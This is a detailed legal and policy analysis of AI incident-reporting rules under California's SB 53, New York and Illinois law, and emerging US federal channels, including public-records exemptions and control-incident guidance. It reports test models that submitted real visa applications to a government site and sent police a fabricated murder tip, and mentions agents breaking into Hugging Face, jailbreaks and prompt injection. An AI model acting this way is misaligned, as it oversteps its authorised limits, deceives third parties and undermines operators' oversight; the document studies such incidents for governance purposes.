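Suppose a chatbot gives a man expert help in making a nerve agent, and he releases it in a concert hall and kills 60 people. On 1 March 2027, the chatbot's developer finds his conversations in its records. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, gives the developer until 16 March to report to Cal OES. If the conversations suggest that an accomplice still has some of the nerve agent, there is an imminent risk of death, and the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois have 72-hour deadlines, so they should already have their reports by 16 March.

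California's form requires only four items, including a short description of the incident, and a developer could complete it in a few sentences. The statute doesn't require the developer to attach the conversations or explain why the model's safeguards failed. The four items are a minimum, so Cal OES could add questions. If the developer learns more after filing, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

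Developers and members of the public can submit reports "confidentially" through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Governor of California (2026) describes as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. The first official to read about the concert hall may therefore be a cybersecurity analyst with no training in chemical weapons.

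Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. The section doesn't require the agency to do anything afterwards, such as investigate, reply to the developer or warn other companies.

The law is stricter about access to the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send every three months. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know the information" and protect them from unauthorized access. Because the rule covers "any reports related to internal use", it may also apply to an incident report if the developer says the incident involved internal use. It wouldn't apply to the report on the concert hall, though Cal OES could choose to restrict it too.

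### What the exemption changes

Subdivision (f) of the section exempts three classes of document from the Public Records Act: incident reports submitted to Cal OES, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The exemption applies whether or not a particular document is sensitive, so the developer's report to Cal OES would be exempt even if the developer had published a full account of the attack on its website.

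Without subdivision (f), Cal OES would have to justify each refusal. Under the Public Records Act, an agency normally has ten days to decide whether to release a record, with a possible extension of 14 days. To withhold the record, it must show that a specific exemption applies or that, on the facts of the case, the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. If it can reasonably separate the sensitive passages, it must release the rest. A requester who disagrees can go to court, where the agency has the burden of proof.

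Cal OES would often have won such a dispute. The Public Records Act already exempts records of investigations, intelligence information and security procedures, and it names Cal OES among the agencies that can use this exemption. It also protects trade secrets. The details of how the man made the nerve agent would almost certainly have stayed secret without any new law.

The exemption matters more for the harmless parts of a report. Under the ordinary public-records rules, a journalist might have received the developer's name, the date and the reasons the attack qualified as a reportable incident, with the chemical details redacted. Subdivision (f) lets Cal OES withhold the whole report without identifying anything dangerous in it.

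Some related records may still be available to the public. The exemption covers reports, but probably not Cal OES's own log of how many it has received or its letters to developers. Cal OES would need another reason to withhold those. The exemption also doesn't clearly cover a warning that a developer sends to the police under the 24-hour rule, because it applies only to reports submitted to Cal OES. The police could instead withhold the warning under the separate exemption for investigation records.

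It is less clear whether the exemption covers a report about an event that turns out not to be a critical safety incident. A cautious company might report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even though a Cal OES official has said that that attack fell below the threshold. Someone requesting the report could argue that it is not "a report of a critical safety incident" and that the ordinary public-records rules apply. Cal OES could reply that the exemption depends on what the company submitted, since otherwise companies would lose protection by being careful.

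### Whether Cal OES could release a report anyway

An exemption from the Public Records Act usually allows an agency to withhold a record but doesn't require it to, as a California appeals court explained in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012). Subdivision (f) doesn't ban disclosure or penalize an official who discloses a report. The natural reading is that Cal OES could publish an incident report unless another law made its contents confidential.

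A developer could make a reasonable argument against that reading. SB 53 lists the public bodies that may receive incident reports and doesn't include the public. It also requires Cal OES to keep trade secrets and security information out of its annual summary, which would achieve little if Cal OES could publish the original reports. The argument is stronger for the internal-use summaries, because the law lets developers submit them confidentially and limits which staff may read them. *Marken* also allows people affected by a planned release to sue to block it if the law requires the agency to keep the record confidential, so a developer could try to protect its trade secrets with such a suit.

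In practice, Cal OES has little reason to publish the reports, because doing so would risk a lawsuit and might discourage companies from giving more detail than the form requires. An agency that releases an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from others, so Cal OES couldn't safely share a report with a single trusted researcher.

The exemption doesn't stop the developer from publishing its own report or make the underlying facts secret in court. Families of the people killed in the concert hall could sue the developer and demand its records, although a judge might restrict who could read them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That case could reveal details that are unavailable through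 a records request.

Employees have fewer options, because SB 53's whistleblower protections don't extend to talking to a newspaper.

### The legislature's reasons

California's constitution requires any law that limits access to public records to include findings on the interest it protects and why that interest needs protection. SB 53's one-sentence finding is that the three kinds of report may contain information whose release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

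This is a good reason to withhold instructions for making a nerve agent or the location of an unfixed security flaw, but a much weaker reason to withhold a whole report years later, after the company has fixed the flaw and retired the model. Yet the exemption has no end date. The finding doesn't mention trade secrets or national security, although other parts of the act protect both.

The legislature made other findings in favour of openness. In the act's opening section, it calls "public-facing information sharing" a key way to increase transparency and describes a need to alert the public, as well as policymakers, to serious risks. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, but those documents mainly describe a company's plans and its tests before release, so they won't explain why the safeguards failed in the concert-hall case.

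### Where SB 53 mentions national security

National security isn't a condition of the public-records exemption, but SB 53 refers to it in four other rules about sharing information.

| Information | Who decides | Effect of a national security concern | Duty to disclose that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident or employee report sent to another public body | Cal OES or the attorney general | They must "strongly consider" the risk before sending it | None |
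| Annual summary of incidents | Cal OES | It must leave out information that would compromise national security | None |
| Annual summary of employee reports | The attorney general | Same as for the summary of incidents | None |
| Published safety framework or transparency report | The developer | It may redact what is necessary to protect national security | Yes, as far as the concern permits |

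Cal OES and the attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but don't have to. They must "strongly consider" risks to national security, trade secrets, public safety and the developer's cybersecurity, but may send a report even if they find such a risk. In the concert-hall case, national security would be a reason to send the full report to the FBI quickly, because the man might have accomplices, but also a reason not to circulate the technical details among 120 state legislators.

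The list of recipients doesn't include cities, counties or other states. A county health department treating the victims would have to rely on the developer's 24-hour warning, if there was one, or on what the police told it. The list may not be exhaustive, but officials would have no express permission to share a report more widely.

Developers have more freedom over the documents they publish themselves. They may remove material to protect national security, public safety, trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original information for five years. For example, a company could write that it had removed the names of certain chemicals for public safety reasons.

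Nobody automatically checks these redactions. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send Cal OES the unredacted version, so a developer that cited national security to hide an embarrassing test result might never have to justify the redaction. The attorney general could sue over a document that didn't comply with the act, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

The redaction rule covers only documents that must be published, so it gives developers no express right to remove material from an incident report. The form requires only a short description, so a developer can avoid most difficulties by writing very little.

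### New York and Illinois

New York's reporting section, as published by the New York State Senate, exempts incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law. It also exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But the duty to send summaries of those assessments is in section 1422, so the cross-reference may be a drafting mistake. A requester could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries, though a court might well reject such a literal reading. The state could still rely on its ordinary exemption for trade secrets.

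New York gives officials more discretion to pass reports on. They may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include a city or another state. The law suggests considering the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need for coordination. Officials "may consider" national security, whereas those in California must strongly consider it. New York's officials must also consider sending reports to the state's attorney general.

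Reports that New York passes on remain exempt from its Freedom of Information Law, so a journalist can't use that law to get a copy that the office has sent to the state police. California's act has no equivalent provision. It exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act, but that act doesn't apply to the legislature, which has a separate open-records law with its own exemptions. A journalist seeking the legislature's copy would have to argue for its release under that law.

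Illinois exempts the same three classes of document as California, plus unredacted audit reports and the working papers of the independent auditors that large developers must hire from 2028. Auditors will see the original versions of redacted documents, which will give Illinois a check on redactions that California lacks. State officials may see less than the auditors, because the developer sends them a redacted copy of the audit report and may keep the permitted redactions even when officials ask for the report itself.

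The wording of Illinois law also suggests that officials may refuse to release incident reports but aren't forbidden to release them. The state's Freedom of Information Act lists exemptions created by other laws. Some entries cover information "prohibited from being disclosed", such as certain information under the Digital Assets Regulation Act, but the entry for the AI act covers information "exempt from disclosure". In 1986, New York's highest court treated the exemptions in that state's public-records law as discretionary.

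New York opened a portal for frontier developers in November 2026, before its reporting duty takes effect in January. The redaction rules in New York and Illinois are much the same as California's.

### A copy sent to Washington

If Cal OES sends a report to a federal agency, California's exemption doesn't protect the federal copy. A journalist could request that copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency would need a federal reason to withhold it. FOIA exempts information protected by other laws only if those laws are federal. New York's rule on copies has the same limit, because a state legislature can't change what federal agencies must disclose.

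Three FOIA exemptions could apply, covering properly classified information, law-enforcement records whose release would cause certain kinds of harm, and confidential commercial information. In the concert-hall case, the FBI could probably withhold its copy while it was looking for accomplices. After a trial, it would have less reason to withhold the whole document. FOIA requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and since 2016 they have generally been allowed to withhold exempt material only if they foresee harm from disclosing it.

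The developer would probably rely on FOIA's exemption for commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether an assurance is always necessary. If a report was forwarded to a federal agency, any assurance the developer received came from California. Cal OES could ask the agency to promise secrecy, but a promise alone can't override FOIA.

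Public access also depends on which federal office receives a report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's new Super Intelligence Force chose an under secretary of war to design a process for AI companies to report incidents. FOIA applies to the Department of War but not to White House staff whose only role is to advise the president. The public could therefore have some right to see a report held by the department but no right to see an identical copy held by one of those advisers.

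A requester might therefore get part of a report from a federal agency after California has refused to release any of it, but only if Cal OES or the attorney general forwards the report and the requester knows which agency received it.

### What the annual summaries can tell researchers

California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, listed no filed summary. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and Illinois's is due by 1 January 2029.

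Cal OES's portal page doesn't list the number of reports received during 2026. No public count is easy to find elsewhere, nor is any dispute over a refused records request. This may mean there have been few reports or none, since no incident during the year clearly met the definition.

The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't define either term or specify which figures to include. At best, a researcher could learn how many incidents developers reported, which of the four categories they fell into, how many involved internal use and how long developers took to report them. Over several years, those figures could show whether thefts of model weights were becoming more common or whether developers were reporting sooner.

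California's anonymized summaries of incident reports under SB 53 probably couldn't show which company or model was involved. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, warned before the law took effect that the public would not learn which models pose a threat. The attorney general must produce a similar anonymized summary of employee reports, and readers may not be able to tell from it whether ten complaints came from ten companies or one.

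A summary is harder to anonymize when it covers very few incidents. If the only incident of 2027 were an attack on a concert hall, readers would recognize it from the summary, and the press would probably already have named the developer. Cal OES might then report only that one incident had occurred. If there were 40 incidents from a dozen companies, it could describe them in far more detail without identifying any company.

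Adding the figures from the three states wouldn't give a national total. A developer covered by all three laws would normally report the same incident to each state, so one attack could appear in three summaries. With the names removed, a researcher might be unable to find the duplicates.

Another problem is that Cal OES doesn't have to disclose when it leaves information out on national security grounds. If a summary lists no chemical weapons incidents, there may have been none, or officials may have judged even a brief mention too dangerous. Cal OES could reduce this doubt by counting every incident in the total and omitting only the details, but the law doesn't require this.

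A case that came to light in October 2026 shows what a count would leave out. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. Another developer could learn from this account to check what its agents do when a test page breaks, but not from an entry reading "one loss-of-control incident, no injuries." The episode probably would not have qualified for California's summary, because nobody was hurt. The public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

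### Secrecy, candour and public learning

The most obvious argument for secrecy is that a detailed report could help the next attacker. An account of how a user got past a chatbot's safeguards could help others do the same, particularly if other companies' models had the same weakness. It could also reveal to a suspect how much the police knew. These risks are a convincing reason to withhold technical details, and often the whole report while the danger lasts.

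Supporters of secrecy can also argue that companies will be more candid if their reports stay confidential. The law requires a report but very little detail, so officials depend on the developer's goodwill for almost everything else, including the cause of the incident and any similar failures the company has noticed. A company that expected journalists and opposing lawyers to read its report would probably write as little as possible.

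The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said incident reporting is meant to ensure that serious events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". Officials can do that without publishing anything, but SB 53 doesn't require them to act on what they read. If Cal OES overlooked a report about a dangerous flaw, people outside government would have no document showing that it had been warned.

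If the reports were public, other developers could also check their own models for the reported faults, and independent researchers could notice when two companies had described one problem in different words. Cal OES could pass on warnings itself, but it has no duty to do so. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Under the state laws, that record will consist mainly of what companies choose to publish and what outsiders discover.

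Other safety reporting systems publish more while still withholding some details. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a public database of reports about medical devices suspected of causing deaths or injuries, which names the manufacturers but removes patients' details. NASA collects confidential accounts of aviation problems and publishes many of them without the names of the people involved. Neither model would fully suit AI incident reports. Removing names protects one pilot among thousands much better than it would protect one of a handful of AI companies, and an AI incident report is more likely than a medical device report to contain information that could help someone kill hundreds of people.

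These examples still weaken the case for exempting every report in full and permanently. California could keep technical details secret and release the rest once the immediate danger had passed. Its ordinary public-records rules already allow something close to this, though they mean more work for Cal OES and somewhat less candid reports. For the concert-hall attack, the public could then learn which safeguard failed and when the company noticed, without learning how to make the nerve agent.

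The changes now under discussion would increase the number of reports but not necessarily make them public. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. CalMatters adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. None of the changes it lists would narrow the public-records exemption. If the legislature adopted them, Cal OES would learn of more incidents sooner, while the public would gain mainly from better statistics, because a larger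 number of incidents is easier to describe without naming anyone.

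## The US federal reporting channel and whether it can replace state reports

SB 53's equivalence route lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of reporting to California, if Cal OES has designated that standard. When the act passed in 2025, there was no obvious federal standard to designate. Since October 2026, the White House has been building a reporting channel under the director of national intelligence, with a Pentagon official leading the design. By December the channel consisted of a public demand, ten voluntary practices and some advice to regulators about liability. None of these is likely to qualify as a substitute for California's rules, and none clearly requires a company to do anything if its chatbot helps a user build a weapon.

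### Twenty visa forms and a false murder tip

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. "Super intelligence" in the name means AI in general, because Trump has directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (MeriTalk, 2026).

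Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The two vice chairs are Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyberattacks, had no visible part in the project.

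The task force had its first case within days, when Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October about 20 visa applications that one of its models had filed on a live government website during testing. The model submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

Another Claude model had sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. During a test on 18 July, it came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder, invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it through the site's form. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone.

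Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Neither California's law nor New York's would have covered the event, because nobody was hurt. If they had, the nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. Most of the delay came in the 72 days before Anthropic noticed what its model had done. A deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that period. Anthropic had begun reviewing its test records in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and only later searched tests in which the model was supposed to have internet access.

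### Whether "not optional" has legal force

The task force responded on 9 October with a statement telling the whole industry that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repetition. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it wrote. The Polish radio station RMF24 reports in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that the task force called the process a critical national security responsibility and warned that it would not tolerate late reports.

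The statement probably creates no legal duty. A presidential task force can't impose one on private companies just by announcing it. The duty would have to come from a statute, or from a rule or order that a statute authorizes. The published accounts of the statement mention none of these, nor any penalty or way of checking whether companies comply. MeriTalk reports that on 17 October Clayton cited the visa forms as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting wasn't already mandatory.

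AI companies still have reasons to take the demand seriously, including their interest in federal contracts. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor points to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Concealing a known fault would weaken a developer's position if the fault later hurt someone and the victim sued. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, sits on the task force. But these laws penalize harm or deception, and a company that quietly fixed a harmless escape might not have violated any of them.

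The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September doesn't fill the gap either. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) summarizes its commitments as adopting safety policies, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations. An auditor might find an unreported incident, but the listed commitments don't include telling the government about it.

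A real reporting process may come from Michael, whom the task force assigned to design one at its first meeting, on 15 October. The task force also adopted a charter that day, starting a 120-day deadline for its report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, a Turkish magazine article. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to a Reuters account in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The account includes no deadline, reporting form or list of reportable events.

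The Pentagon is worth involving because it has people who understand nerve agents and cyber weapons and hold clearances that most state officials lack. But it is also a large customer for AI and may not want to press a supplier about a fault in a model that its own forces rely on. Although a state emergency agency lacks the Pentagon's expertise, it has much less reason to protect the supplier. This is a fairly strong argument for keeping the state reports even if the federal channel turns out to be good.

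### The November advice on liability

The task force tried to make companies less afraid of reporting. At the meeting on 12 November, officials advised federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. The officials argued that the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, as retold by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

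Press accounts disagree about which companies would benefit. Shorouk News reports that the advice is meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer a cyberattack because AI has overwhelmed their defences. Reuters similarly describes options for critical infrastructure operators, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward without fear of legal consequences.

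Geller's version is probably more reliable here because he quotes the guidance directly. The quoted passage concerns organizations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes a bank whose defences failed against an AI agent much better than it describes the laboratory that lost control of the agent. The two versions overlap when an AI company is itself the victim, for example when someone steals its model weights. But if Geller is right, the advice gives a developer no new reason to report that its chatbot helped a customer plan an attack.

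The protection is limited, whoever benefits. A federal agency can often choose not to bring a case, but the task force can't repeal the statutes that agencies enforce. Its advice doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't end California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Only legislation could do that. Some senators have proposed limiting both cyber liability and state enforcement against large technology firms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, opposes this plan in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

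### The ten practices of 16 October

The most detailed part of the federal channel is a joint document on incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. CISA, the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it the day after the task force's first meeting. The document is voluntary and expressly not legal guidance, according to the National Law Review (2026), which summarizes its ten practices.

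| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Restrict what agents can reach. 2. Prepare staff through drills, severity scores and risk assessments. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor agents, their software and the network. 4. Stop agents from reading or tampering with the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Preserve the evidence, including model weights and logs. 6. Shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones. |
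| Recover | 7. Verify that containment works before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Tell the organisations affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public where appropriate. |

Several of the practices would have helped in the 2026 incidents. The first limits a test agent to sites on an approved list, which would have kept Anthropic's model away from the State Department's real form. The third includes planting "canaries", signals that alert staff when an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't. The fifth requires a company to record each step an agent takes, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct an attack from the victim's logs. The agencies also recommend that engineers replay an incident after fixing the controls, to make sure the new controls would have caught it.

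Under the reporting practices, a company should first meet every legal duty to report, including any duty to tell CISA about a cyberattack. It should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with two specialist centres, a civilian one at NIST and a military one at the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which computers it broke into.

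A *control incident* is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The AI system causes a control incident, whereas an ordinary cyber incident is an attack on a computer system. An event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agencies' other examples include moving physical machinery without authorization, contacting outsiders and making unauthorized payments.

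A *near-miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Neither definition requires injury or damage, so both are much wider than California's rule on loss of control.

The visa forms look like a control incident, as Hoefer also observes. The model had instructions to use a practice form but contacted a real government department. The police tip is harder to classify. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the model was carrying out its task as it understood it, but nobody told it to send an invented sighting to real detectives. One harmless form might not be "significant", but it could still be a near-miss. The company has to make that judgement itself, and the practices provide no penalty for getting it wrong.

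### Why a person seeking weapons help falls outside

Suppose a man claims to be a vaccine researcher and persuades a chatbot to help him grow a dangerous pathogen. The chatbot's answers break its developer's rules, but they don't count as "uninstructed" because that term covers only actions that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. The agencies also treat an agent as instructed when it obeys a prompt injection, which is a hidden instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read.

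The near-miss category doesn't cover this case, because a near-miss is a risk of a control incident. If police arrested the man before he finished, the developer would still have nothing to share with NIST or the NSA under the ninth practice.

The agencies' distinction makes sense for engineers. A developer whose model obeys a malicious user needs better safeguards against misuse, while one whose model breaks out of a test on its own needs better containment and may have to retrain the model. Recording both kinds of incident in one file would make it harder to notice a pattern in either. The practices are also mainly for companies testing unreleased agents, often with reduced safeguards, when the public has no access to the model.

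But these are reasons for a second channel for misuse, and the federal government hasn't announced one. The task force's October demand may be broader than the practices. Hoefer reads it as covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The man's vaccine story might count as a jailbreak. If the chatbot had answered a plain request, no one would have bypassed its safeguards, and it would be harder to say what the "incident" was.

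The practices do cover an agent that exceeds a malicious user's instructions. If the man asks an agent to order laboratory equipment, and the agent breaks into the supplier's records on its own and removes a security check, the break-in could well be a control incident, because neither he nor the developer directed it. The developer could then report it to NIST and the NSA, and the report might also reveal why the man wanted the equipment.

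Like the state laws, the October practices leave out dangerous test results. They don't cover a model giving researchers a nerve-agent recipe on request, because the model did what the researchers asked.

### Earlier plans for reporting dangerous capabilities

The federal government used to require reports of such test results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models share information with the Commerce Department. When the administration began to implement the rule three months later, companies had to disclose their safety test results but did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in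 January 2025.

In 2024, Joe O'Brien and co-authors at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a system specifically for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. Anyone who found that a model could, for example, help design a pathogen would tell a central government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important findings to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for the threat. Reports could be mandatory or voluntary. The proposal resembles how security researchers disclose software flaws to give defenders time before attackers learn of the problem.

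The comparison with software flaws only partly holds. A software company can usually fix a flaw within weeks, but a government may need years to prepare for a new way of making a pathogen. An early warning about a weapon is therefore more valuable than one about a software flaw, and more dangerous if it leaks.

The remaining federal arrangements in late 2026 are voluntary. Trump signed an order in June that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The NSA and the NIST centre do the testing, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. Federal testers might well discover that a model can help with a nerve agent, but they would not learn from these tests that a particular customer had already asked for that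 help. On 15 October the task force also asked the president's science advisers to study biosecurity and dual-use risks, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), so its recommendations could still address misuse.

### The Moran bill and other pending federal rules

The AI Incident Reporting Act would come closer to covering the man with the pathogen, because its reporting triggers include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the bill in June 2026. Reports would be due to the Commerce Department within seven days, and Congress would get notice within 48 hours. The bill would also protect classified material.

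Because of the word "threats", a company might have to report a user who had made real progress towards a weapon, even if the police stopped him. No state law requires such a report. It would be hard to decide when a conversation becomes a threat.

Under the Moran bill, reports of weapons-related incidents would go to Commerce, a civilian department, whereas under Michael's process the first person to read them might be in the Pentagon.

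The bill is not law and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Moran could introduce it again, but Democrats will control the new House. Moira Bergin, a Democratic committee official, said on 2 December that members felt pressure to respond to recent outages and the growing threat of AI-driven attacks (MeriTalk, *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*). She was speaking about cybersecurity in general, so her remarks are only weak evidence that the House would take up a bill like Moran's.

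Two other federal measures would cover related cases. One is a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. It could apply to some contractors whose work the state laws exclude as lawful federal activity.

The other measure is a rule that CISA is finishing under a 2022 law on cyber incidents. It would require most larger companies in 16 critical sectors, including chemicals, nuclear power and the defence industry, to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours. The final version was under White House review on 1 October and will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The victim has the duty to report, so if an AI agent attacked a chemical plant, the plant's owner would report the attack. The company that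 built the agent would not have to do so under this rule unless its own systems were also compromised.

### How California's equivalence route works

SB 53 would let developers switch to a federal standard if one is ever created that serves the same purpose as California's. Subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, set out the process.

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
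2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by following the designated standard.
3. From then on, the developer counts as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation.

Cal OES may designate a federal document only if its requirements or standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and the document is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The act states that the document need not require any report to California.

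Cal OES doesn't have to designate anything, even a federal law that clearly qualifies. But it must revoke a designation if the standard stops meeting the conditions. California agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and allow at least 45 days for comments, so Cal OES would find it hard to designate a standard unnoticed.

If Cal OES had designated a standard under which developers report to the Pentagon, the chatbot's developer in the concert-hall case would send its report there and have no further duty to California under SB 53's reporting section. State officials would know about the attack from the police and the news, but they might never see the developer's account of how the chatbot contributed. Federal officials could share it, but SB 53 cannot require them to. The attack would also be missing from California's annual summary, which covers only incidents that Cal OES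 has reviewed.

Federal reporting would also replace the 24-hour warning for imminent danger, because that rule is in the same section. A federal standard without a similar warning should therefore fail the equivalence test. Large developers would still have to send Cal OES their summaries of risk from internal use, since that duty comes from a different section.

California could still enforce the standard, because a developer would violate SB 53 if it declared that it would follow the federal rule and then did not. However, the attorney general would first have to find out that the developer had never sent the federal agency a required report. The agency might decline to confirm what it had received, particularly if the incident involved classified work.

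The route has advantages. A company dealing with an emergency would have to write only one report, and officials with relevant clearances and expertise would read it. The legislature could have achieved much of this while requiring the company to send Cal OES a copy. Because it did not, a company can meet its state duty with a report that no state official sees.

### Whether any federal measure could qualify

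| | California SB 53 | October practices | Moran bill | CISA's cyber rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Voluntary | Not enacted | Not yet in effect |
| Main recipient | Cal OES | NIST and the NSA | Commerce Department | CISA |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No fixed deadline for voluntary reports | 7 days | 72 hours |
| User gets weapons help but nobody is harmed | Not reportable | Not covered | Possibly reportable | Not covered |

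Being voluntary doesn't by itself disqualify the October practices. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a guidance document, and it refers to documents that "state" standards as well as those that impose them. A developer that chose a designated guidance document would be bound by it under California law.

The practices fail instead because they leave out two of California's four categories. They do not cover the concert-hall attack, because the killer directed the chatbot, or the theft of model weights by a foreign spy, which is outside the definition of a control incident. They are stricter than SB 53 on loss of control, since they require no injury and include near-misses, and they would probably catch many cases in which a model deceives its developer. But even with broader coverage of these two categories, the practices are hard to describe as substantially equivalent to SB 53.

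Using the practices as a substitute for state reports would also be somewhat circular, because the ninth practice tells companies to meet their legal reporting duties first, which include SB 53's, and to share information voluntarily afterwards. It would be difficult to say when a developer had violated a standard that left sharing to its own choice, so California could end up with a rule that no company could break.

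The Moran bill has a better chance of replacing state reports, but only if Congress enacts it. Its seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, and its trigger for weapons threats could be broader than anything in SB 53. Cal OES would still have to compare the rest of the final text with all four of California's categories. If the federal law left out stolen weights or deceptive models, for example, strong coverage of biological weapons might not be enough. The bill would also need an equivalent of the 24-hour warning.

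California may change its standard before then. Governor Newsom's proposals would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 48 hours. A seven-day deadline would then be hard to defend as substantially equivalent. If Cal OES had already designated the federal law, it would probably have to revoke the designation.

CISA's rule would meet even a 72-hour deadline, and it would cover stolen weights without requiring an injury, if the developer is one of the companies it regulates. But its purpose is to track cyberattacks on critical sectors, so it probably fails the condition about catastrophic risk. It also wouldn't cover a chatbot that teaches someone to make a pathogen. Combining it with the October practices wouldn't help, because SB 53 appears to require each designated document to meet the conditions on its own, and the two together still wouldn't cover the chatbot case.

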